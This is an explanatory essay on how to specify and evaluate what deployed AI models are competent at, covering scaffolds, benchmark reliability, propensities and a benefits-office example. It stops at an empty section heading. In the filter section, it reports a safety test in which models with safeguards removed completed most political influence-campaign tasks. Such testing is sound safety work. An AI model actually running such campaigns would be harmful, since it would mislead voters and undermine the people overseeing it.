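# What a Deployed AI Model Is Competent At: Individuating and Evaluating Competences

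## What a claim of competence says

A competence is a standing capacity of a system to succeed at a kind of task under stated conditions. People ascribe competences to artificial intelligence (AI) models when they say that a model can pass a bar exam, translate Turkish or write working code. Researchers more often call a competence a "capability". A system's performance is what it does on one occasion or one test. Evaluators observe only performances and infer the competence from them. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that this inference presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

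They contrast general-purpose language models with older machine learning systems. An algorithm for detecting a rare disease has to flag patients who have it and avoid false alarms in the population where hospitals will use it. Evaluators can work out what to measure from that job. Plain accuracy is a poor choice, because an algorithm that never flags anyone would be right about nearly every patient. A general-purpose language model has no single job like this. One question on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once, so evaluators can't tell from a higher score which ability has improved.

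### The model and the product around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Other software uses the scores to pick a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The scores are computed by a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes mistakes. Programmers do not write them by hand. The examples the model learns from are its training data.

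A model's prompt is the text it receives. Users of a commercial product usually write only part of it, because the product wraps the model in a scaffold, which is software such as standing instructions, search tools, memory and filters. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that much of the scaffold may be invisible to the user, who sees a chat window and no sign that the model has just queried an outside database.

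In an invented case, a town's benefits office receives several hundred letters a week about housing support, child allowances and disability payments, and buys an AI assistant to draft the replies. The assistant contains a language model from a large developer, standing instructions about tone and about which cases to pass to a clerk, a search tool that fetches passages from the current regulations, and a filter that blocks replies containing another person's data. The office deploys the assistant by using it on real letters. The deployment distribution is the mix of letters that then arrives, including the share of easy and hard ones.

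Models are tested before deployment. A single question or problem in a test is an item, and a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who tests whether a model can do mathematics by writing 1,000 items that each ask for the product of two three-digit numbers. The researcher might score the answers by accuracy, the share that are exactly right, or by average error, how far they fall from the right answer on average. A model that always missed by one would get zero on accuracy but look almost perfect on average error. The vendor of the benefits assistant reports 94 percent correct on its benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions about benefit rules.

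### Five places to fill

Harding and Sharadin take claims about capability to have the form "M is able to φ", where M names a model and φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for something it might do. That is how people talk, and the form is too short to test. Written out in full, a competence claim has five places: *system S succeeds at task type T, under conditions C, at rate r, for a reason that makes the success no accident.*

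S is the system being tested for the competence. It may be the weights alone, the weights with certain settings, or the whole product. Harding and Sharadin take S to be the mathematical function alone and count all the software around it as part of the circumstances, though they grant that this choice is largely conventional. The benefits office will care about the whole product, since that is what it bought.

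T is the task type, the description that groups cases together as one task. The same letter on the clerk's desk fits both "answering letters about benefits" and "answering letters about housing support from tenants with one employer". How broad to make the description is a hard question, which philosophers call the generality problem.

The conditions C are everything an evaluator holds fixed or varies around an item, such as the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each next piece of text is) and the time allowed. These conditions have large effects on language models' results. Jo and Wilson write the observed result on an item as the sum of the model's underlying ability on that item, separate shifts due to phrasing, settings and surrounding context, and random noise. The noise averages out over many trials, but the shifts may not, because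 an evaluator who always uses the same awkward phrasing will get the same distortion every time.

The rate r is how often the system succeeds, so measuring it requires a rule for what counts as success. The rule must settle, for example, whether a reply is correct if it states the right amount but the wrong deadline for an appeal. No single rate is the threshold for competence, because a rate that is fine for suggesting recipes may be far too low for telling a family whether it can pay the rent.

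The last place is the easiest to forget, but the case of Clever Hans shows why it is needed. Hans was a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering sums by tapping a hoof, which he did even when his trainer was away. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 keynote lecture. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood where Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans usually succeeded because he read small changes of expression that told him when to stop, not because he could do arithmetic. Similarly, an assistant that had memorised the office's published sample letters and their replies could score well on a test using those letters without having the competence being tested. Harding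 and Sharadin handle such cases with a conditional analysis of ability, on which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it were, loosely speaking, trying to.

Everyday claims leave most of these places empty. Even the *International AI Safety Report* opens its introduction with the claim that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. The task type is fairly clear, and the pass mark gives a rate of sorts, but the sentence doesn't specify which systems passed, what tools and prompts they had, or whether the questions were in their training data. That is reasonable in an introduction, but it becomes a problem when somebody has to act on the claim.

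Suppose the benefits office tests the assistant on 400 letters over a month. Experienced clerks judge 288 of the 300 routine replies correct (96 percent), but only 61 of the 100 replies to letters in which two or more benefits interact. From the same results, Ruth, who runs the correspondence desk, concludes that the assistant is competent, while Samir, who handles appeals, concludes that it is not.

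| Place in the claim | Ruth | Samir |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The product as installed for the trial | The product as the vendor updates it over a three-year contract |
| Task type | Replying to routine letters | Replying to any letter the office receives |
| Conditions | A clerk reads every draft before posting | Replies go out unread |
| Rate | At least 9 in 10 correct | At least 99 in 100 correct |
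| Reason for success | Has not asked | The reply must follow from the regulation now in force |

Once the places are filled, Ruth and Samir disagree about much less. Ruth's claim is about routine letters and Samir's denial is about all letters, so both can be true, and the trial supports both. The office still has to decide which claim matters for its purposes, and Samir's does if it plans to post replies unread. The spreadsheet also doesn't show whether the 288 good replies came from old templates that happen to match this year's rules. If they did, Ruth's figure will fall when the rules change.

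In 2025, a real dispute of this kind reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the US. The American company Workado had claimed that its tool for telling human writing from AI writing was more than 98 percent accurate "across all types of text", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic text, and that independent testing on general-purpose content found 53 percent accuracy, where a coin toss would get about 50. The advertised rate was precise, but Workado claimed it for a much wider type of task than the one for which, on the FTC's account, the model had been trained.

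### Propensity, usefulness and general intelligence

A competence is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours or passes over people of a certain age or gender. It finds the best allocation when those factors are absent. When they are present, its allocations get worse because of this propensity, not because it lacks ability.

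The two also behave differently in the mathematics. More competence never lowers the chance of success, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, commonly gives the chance of success on an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance climbs. At θ = b the chance is one half, and it goes on rising towards 1 as ability grows. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues let θ stand for the strength of the tendency and give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They then multiply two such curves:

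P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The resulting curve is high between the limits and falls on both sides, with the factor A scaling its peak to 1. As u goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the one for competence. Their example is a system that likes red things and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100, a slight liking for red is enough to make the system fail when the blue pot holds $101, but it takes a strong liking when the blue pot holds $200. The system's ability to compare two numbers is the same in both cases.

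To test the model, the researchers wrote deliberately easy questions, so that failures would reflect tendencies more than lack of ability, and pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of four propensities. One was "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters one does not know about. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted results better than either alone. The researchers induced these tendencies on purpose, so the evidence is thinner for the milder ones a product might have in ordinary use. The benefits office should still want to know whether its assistant is ultracrepidarian. An assistant that answers confidently about self-employed claimants when it ought to refer them to a clerk will get letters wrong, and changing its standing instructions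 might help where a more able model would not.

Regulators have taken up the distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for developers on 10 July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists model capabilities, such as long-horizon planning and tool use, separately from model propensities, such as discriminatory bias and the tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up). The line between the two is not always clear. The chapter lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, although in the five-part form it would be a low value of r.

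Competence is also distinct from usefulness. The assistant might draft correct replies that take a clerk longer to check than to write from scratch, which would make it competent but useless. An assistant that drafts poorly may still save time if its mistakes are easy to spot. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which typically involve human subjects and measure how the system's help affects them. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict practical value or risk. Weak tests cause part of that gap, but some of it would remain even with perfect tests because value also depends on the workplace. Harding and Sharadin add that a user may be able to do something with a model that the model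 cannot do alone. For example, inexperienced programmers might produce malware with the help of a model that could not write it unaided.

A competence, or even a long list of them, does not amount to general intelligence. Mitchell quotes researchers who warn against concluding from correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that a system has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning, which they think also requires common sense, adaptability and other qualities. That conclusion might be true of a given system, but it needs separate evidence because it moves from a narrow type of task to a very broad one. Whether a test measures the broad quality it is named for is a question of construct validity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same systems do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. Success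 at hard problems, usually a fair sign that a person will manage easy ones, is therefore a weaker sign for these systems.

### Who acts on competence claims

Buyers need competence claims to decide which work to hand over. Carro and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that adopters ask whether a system can automate specific tasks within their organisation. This question fixes most of the places in the claim, since the system is the product on offer, the task type is the buyer's own caseload and the conditions are those of the buyer's office. The vendor's score of 94 percent on multiple-choice questions doesn't fill any of these places the way the benefits office needs.

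Developers must also decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and for dangerous abilities they have reason to fill the places in a competence claim differently than a buyer would. The European Commission's chapter asks for a full assessment of systemic risks before a model goes on the market, including the most advanced versions that have few or no safeguards. It also describes "elicitation", technical work to bring out everything a model can do, so that testers do not mistake a badly prompted model for a harmless one. A buyer wants frequent success under one set of conditions, while a safety team worries about success under any conditions an attacker might arrange. As Harding and Sharadin remark about harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern. A model that fails at a task too often to be sold for it can therefore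 still succeed often enough to need safeguards before release.

Regulators may have to decide whether a model is safe enough for the market, or whether a company may keep making its claims about a product. The Workado case involved the second decision. The FTC approved its final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order still lets the company advertise, but forbids it to make any claim about how well an AI-detection product works unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it when it makes the claim.

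Users make the smallest and most frequent decision, which is whether to rely on a particular answer. A clerk reading the model's draft can look up the regulation. A tenant who receives the letter usually cannot, and has to take the office's word that the model is competent in the housing support rules for a case like theirs.

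## Which system has the competence: weights, settings or whole product

A benefits office's letter to a tenant may be the joint work of a neural network, the software around it and perhaps a clerk who corrected the draft. In a competence claim, an evaluator could take the system S to be the network alone or any larger combination. Results for one choice may not hold for another.

### From the bare function to the user

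The narrowest candidate is the scoring function that the weights compute. It works on tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens. Harding and Sharadin take this function as the system S. They disregard which chips it runs on because people rarely claim that a model can do something only on particular hardware. The function can't write text by itself, but evaluators can test whether it scores the right token higher than the wrong ones.

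With a tokenizer and sampling settings, the system can produce text. The software typically turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T, the "temperature", is a number that the operator chooses. Suppose the assistant has to state how many days a tenant has to appeal. The correct token, "30", scores 2, the wrong token "60" scores 0, and no other token has a realistic chance. At T = 1 the software writes "30" about 88 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 it does so 98 percent of the time, and at T = 2 only 73 percent. The weights are the same in all three cases.

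The vendor sells a larger system, the model with its whole scaffold. The product and its user together form a still larger one. A clerk who knows which facts to put in the request may get correct drafts from an assistant that fails when a new colleague uses it.

### The fixed-point rule

Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as a convention, so they want evaluators to choose it for its usefulness. Under their "fixed point" rule, it makes sense to count a feature of the scaffold as part of the model if it stays the same across all evaluations of that model, while any feature that evaluators vary belongs to the background conditions. They count only the bare function as the model because researchers do vary the rest, sometimes even the tokenizer. In one experiment they cite, changing how the input was split into tokens significantly improved language models' results on a set of abstract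 puzzles.

The rule gives different answers depending on whose evaluations count. A laboratory that tries one set of weights with ten prompts and four search tools holds only the weights fixed, so it treats the weights as the model. The benefits office tests a single product as installed, so its system includes everything inside the product. Neither is wrong, but a vendor who quotes the laboratory's score to the office is giving it a score for the weights, not for the installed product.

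Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, which changes its weights. Harding and Sharadin count the models before and after fine-tuning as two different models, because they see only a difference of degree between tuning a model and training it in the first place. They add that if a fine-tune needs very little training to produce an ability, that can be indirect evidence that the original model already had it. So if the vendor tunes its model on the office's old letters, the earlier test results belong to a different system. Those results may still be a good guide to the new system, but someone has to show that they are.

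Silent updates are harder to handle because the product keeps its name while the system behind it changes. A developer may replace the weights or rewrite the standing instructions without telling customers, so a test from March may describe a system that nobody can use in June. Samir judged the assistant as the vendor would update it over a three-year contract, so his question was about a series of systems. Testing the first one cannot settle that question, because the answer depends partly on how carefully the vendor checks its updates.

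An apparent change in competence after an update can also come from the test. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between versions because the newer version formatted its code in a way the scoring rule could not handle.

The rule works less well for complex scaffolds. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when software chains many calls to a language model in complicated ways, evaluators should treat the result as a new model. But their rule depends on whether a feature stays fixed, not on how complex it is. Under the rule, an elaborate scaffold that researchers swap in and out is still a background condition, and a short instruction that nobody ever removes is part of the model. It is simpler to count the scaffold as part of S whenever the claim is about something people will use with that scaffold.

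### An ability behind a filter

Suppose the benefits assistant's filter caught every draft that contained another claimant's data. The product then couldn't leak such data to a tenant, although the model inside might still produce it daily. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its generic ability and lacks only a deployment-specific one. They say the filter "masks" the ability, a term they borrow from the philosophy of dispositions. They compare this to wrapping a vase in thick, secure bubble wrap. People who can break vases keep that general ability even though they can't break this one while it is wrapped.

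Harding and Sharadin grant that real filters are imperfect. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a real case that comes close to pure masking from outside. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether its models could plan and run a political influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half. This is not a pure case of masking because Anthropic credits the refusals to training as well as safeguards. Training changes the weights, which by Harding and Sharadin's account makes a new model.

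Masking also shows a weakness in the fixed-point rule. If a developer never tested its model without the filter, the filter would be constant across all evaluations and would count as part of the model. The record would then omit the dangerous ability, although anyone who obtained the weights could restore it. The European Commission's chapter closes this gap by calling for assessments of versions with few or no safeguards. A safety team therefore has reason to choose a narrow S even when every customer uses the wide one.

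### One model under several scaffolds

Several recent studies kept the model the same and changed the software around it. Most of them concern agents, which are models in a software loop that lets them act, for example by running code or searching the web, and read the results before the next step. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three such loops on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. In the simplest loop, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a whole plan before using any tool.

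On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds if runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. The results did not support this prediction, although GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points on the same questions. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, so part of Opus 4.7's larger gap may come from the tool and not from the design of the loop. Buyers who get the tool and the loop in one package have little reason to separate their effects.

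Changing the scaffold can shift a model's score on coding tests slightly or substantially. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8 percent with a scaffold of roughly a hundred lines of code and at 77.6 percent with a much richer one. On a different coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports 45.9 percent for the same model under a standardised scaffold (or "harness") and 55.4 percent under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The paper points out that gaps of this size are much larger than the 2 to 4 points that researchers often report as a meaningful advance in models.

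The ranking of models can also change with the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o averaged the equivalent of 10 successes under one scaffold and 6 under another. It tied with Claude Haiku under one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet under a second and came last under a third. This is weak evidence about rankings, because with only 15 tasks a single extra success can reorder the models.

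Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had far more data: about 30,000 task attempts from 22 benchmarks. They asked how well a ranking would hold up if evaluators drew new tasks and new scaffolds of the same general kind. Their measure of reliability runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1, where it is all signal. For models tested on t tasks with s scaffolds, it is

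reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t·s)].

Each V is a variance, the spread in results that comes from one source. V(model) is the spread due to lasting differences between models, and V(model × scaffold) is the spread due to some models working better with some scaffolds than with others. In this formula, a good fit between model and scaffold counts as noise. When the claim is about the complete system, the fit moves into the numerator and counts as signal, because a buyer benefits from it.

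The same data therefore support claims about a fixed pair of model and scaffold much better than claims about the model itself. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for the pairs and 0.148 to 0.841 for the models. Adding tasks does little to close the gap. As t grows without limit, the formula reduces to V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]. If the two variances were equal, reliability could not exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four. On the benchmarks in the study, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

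However, Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks, in which the rank order of systems stayed stable although their absolute scores became harder to predict. The benefits office needs an absolute rate for its own letters, so neither finding justifies using a score from another scaffold.

Even the word "model" has no settled definition in this work. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models, which makes the reasoning effort setting part of S.

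### Developer interface or public product

The choice of system became a public dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, presented a study of seven AI platforms, which the nonprofit had commissioned. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

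Anthropic questioned whether the test had evaluated its product. A company spokesperson said that the testers had done part of the work through an API, an interface that lets developers' software send requests to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses internally and found them comparable.

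The two sides were arguing about real differences. According to Anthropic, the Claude.ai website adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation and shows a banner that sends people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service. It can also search the web. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains that search matters so much here because a model's training ends well before polling day, so the model has to get current facts about a race from web pages. ChatGPT gained another source while the testers were collecting October's answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that voting data from the organisation Democracy Works was live in the product. Such an addition can make ChatGPT better at voting questions without changing any weights.

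Neither side's argument settles the matter. Anthropic said that safeguards may have been missing, which is not evidence that they would have corrected the answers. The nonprofit's comparison addresses that point directly and supports the nonprofit's reading, but it was internal, and outsiders cannot tell from the word "comparable" how many answers differed. Asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day and publishing the paired answers would nearly settle it. The testers would still have to decide whether to score the text of the answer or the whole screen, because a wrong date beside a link to the right one is a different failure from a wrong date alone.

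McQue also reported that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on the website to improve its handling of requests for voting advice. Earlier results on such requests may no longer describe what visitors see. This problem also arose before this election. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) describes a test in which experts rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate. In it, the testers said they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots.

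### When the user is part of the system

Even a test of the complete product leaves out the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much that omission can matter. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 UK adults and asked them to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever it normally would at home, mostly internet search or prior knowledge.

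The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. These participants did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

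The transcripts let Bean and colleagues see where the relevant conditions got lost.

| What the researchers scored | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Anything mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

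Some of the loss came from participants' first messages, which left out necessary information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More was lost afterwards, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones.

The models had the competence that the direct test measured, which was naming a relevant condition when a doctor had already written down the facts that mattered. The gap between the two results was not entirely the users' fault. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms are important, and a better product might ask more questions and present fewer guesses. A health service that plans to offer a chatbot to the public needs the experiment's result, because the experiment measured how well a user and a model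 together got from symptoms to a decision.

Tests without real users did not reliably predict how well people did with the same models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 percent of the time, but their scores on that task were unrelated to people's scores across scenarios. A model sometimes scored above 80 percent on multiple-choice medical questions while people using it scored below 20 percent.

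Nobody in the study was ill, and the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024 with models that newer ones have since surpassed. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's products, but the reason for measuring the pair separately still applies.

### Identifying the system under test

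An evaluator can prevent much of this confusion by recording enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system. The record of the benefits office's trial of 400 letters would need entries like these.

| Part of the system | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | The developer's dated model identifier, not just the brand name, and any fine-tuning |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on length and time |
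| Instructions | The full text, with its version date |
| Tools and memory | What the assistant could search, the date of the regulations it searched, and what it kept from earlier letters |
| Filters | Which ones were active, and what happened to blocked drafts |
| Access | The installed product, a public website or a developer interface |
| People | Who wrote the requests, and whether the score is for the draft or for the letter after a clerk's corrections |
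| Dates | The first and last day of testing, and any known update in between |

Starace provides an example of such a record. Starace used dated identifiers where suppliers offered them and warned that the preview version of Google's Gemini could not be fixed with one. Starace also disclosed a patch to the testing software and the decision to run every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the original plan.

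A vendor may refuse to disclose its instructions or to say when it changes the weights. The office can still record the product, the date and the means of access, and run the same 50 routine letters through the assistant every month. A set this small would reveal a large drop in performance, but it could easily miss a fall from 96 to 90 percent, a difference of three letters.

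## Competence and performance: when success or failure counts

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, by which he meant a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who speaks perfect English will now and then say "I swimmed yesterday", which Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives as an example of faulty performance in a competent speaker. Limits on memory and attention cause many such failures. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

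Firestone wants researchers to treat the failures of machines as psychologists treat those of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised. Testing without such obstacles can also confirm an inability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This was much better evidence of a missing competence than a failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract.

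Firestone describes three ways to compare people and image-recognition programs more fairly. One is to give the machine a human limit. Some programs change their label for a photograph after alterations too small for people to see, but the human eye may lose those details. When a team passed images through a model of the retina before the programs labeled them, the alterations that turned a cat into a dog became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called them dogs. Another way is to give people a machine's limit. Labeling a patch of noise "crossword puzzle" seems less foolish when the program has to choose from a fixed list. People choosing from similar lists agreed with the programs more often than chance.

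A fair comparison between people and programs sometimes requires separate test materials for each. In one study, people's recognition of cropped photographs dropped sharply below a critical size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. When another team chose crops by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped sharply. Another difference between people and networks held up under this kind of scrutiny. Nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although people and networks chose between the same two labels and eyesight didn't explain the gap. Firestone takes this to show that those networks really can't do the task.

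### Seat, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts: the innermost ability (the seat), the agent's overall internal state (the shape) and the external circumstances (the situation) (Gómez Alonso, 2021, *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*). A good driver keeps the seat of her competence while she is asleep or drunk, but to drive well she must also be awake and sober, on a road with a decent surface and enough light.

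Any ability fails under some conditions, whether in the agent or its surroundings, so somebody has to decide which conditions matter. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa holds that the conditions under which a society values good performance help to settle this. That is why nobody calls a driver incompetent for failing to steer while asleep. People have had far less time to form shared expectations about language models, so evaluators need to write down the conditions under which a model's success or failure counts.

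In the town's benefits assistant, the seat is roughly the model's weights, the shape is settings such as the amount of reasoning allowed, and the situation includes the clerk's request and the regulations the search tool can reach. A claim about the bare model concerns the seat, while a claim about the installed product concerns all three.

### From one success to the conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin build their definition of a capability by discarding simpler ones. Their running example is whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. They reject the simplest definition, on which classifying one vase correctly is enough, because Kevin may have guessed. They also imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text at all, including a perfect reply to a tenant, but nobody would conclude from such a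 reply that it can answer letters. One failure doesn't show that Kevin lacks the ability either, since he may have been distracted or the room may have been too dark.

On the next definition, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant cases. Philosophers call this the orthodox analysis, and Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning assume something like it. It fixes both faults because it excludes UNIFORM and implies that Kevin still has his ability in a dark room, since he would succeed in a bright one.

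However, Kevin could succeed reliably without being able to detect forgeries. He might have memorised the labels of these vases, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn. Researchers found something similar in BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. That shortcut fails on a pair like "the clerk paid the tenant" and "the tenant paid the clerk", which contain the same words but don't imply each other. When the researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

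Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions under which the following holds reliably: whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, the model succeeds at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for this, without claiming that a model has intentions. In symbols, with B for the background conditions and r for the required rate, the last two definitions are roughly

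orthodox: for some B, P(success | B) ≥ r

conditional: for some B, P(success | attempt, B) ≥ r.

The conditional version counts only attempts, so Kevin's sorting by wear does not count toward his competence at detecting forgeries. Some failures do not count either. If the benefits assistant answers a question about housing support with only a polite greeting, it has not attempted the task, so the reply is not evidence that it would get the rules wrong.

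Changing a prompt can affect how often a model attempts a task and how often its attempts succeed. If lucky accidents don't count, the overall success rate is the product of these two rates. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly raise the rate of attempts, because they make clear which task the user wants done, while asking the model to write out intermediate steps mainly raises the rate of success per attempt. If an assistant attempts 90 percent of letters and succeeds on 80 percent of those, it answers 72 percent of all letters correctly. The office would want to know which of the two rates to improve.

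### Testing an attempt on 23 + 34

Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output is an attempt at X by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. If it is an attempt at X, the output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" The table shows the expected output after two changes to the input, depending on the instruction that came before the sum.

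| Instruction before the sum | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Attempt at addition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57" | 57 | 57 | No, it ignores a change that matters |
| "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60" | Probably a new number | Probably a new number | No, it varies when nothing relevant has changed |

When the model is instructed to output 57, the better explanation of its answer is that it is repeating a number on request. If so, changing the instruction to "output 61" should change the answer to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should leave it at 57. Testing whether the model is choosing at random takes more than one trial, because a model choosing evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 would still repeat 57 after a rewording about one time in eleven.

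A model can attempt a task without succeeding. One that answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34 gets both sums wrong but passes the test, and it may well be trying to add. An evaluator should choose a change that alters the right answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 alters both numbers, but a model that adds correctly will still answer 57. To decide whether two letters count as "the same output", the office would have to compare the amounts, deadlines and reasons given rather than the wording, because an assistant with random sampling will seldom write a letter the same way twice.

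Real results often fall between the rows of the table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is, so some of the successes probably owed more to guessing plausible text than to applying the rule. Newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them. People are also prone to this, for example when they miss a typing error in a predictable sentence.

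### Models that never try, and other hard cases

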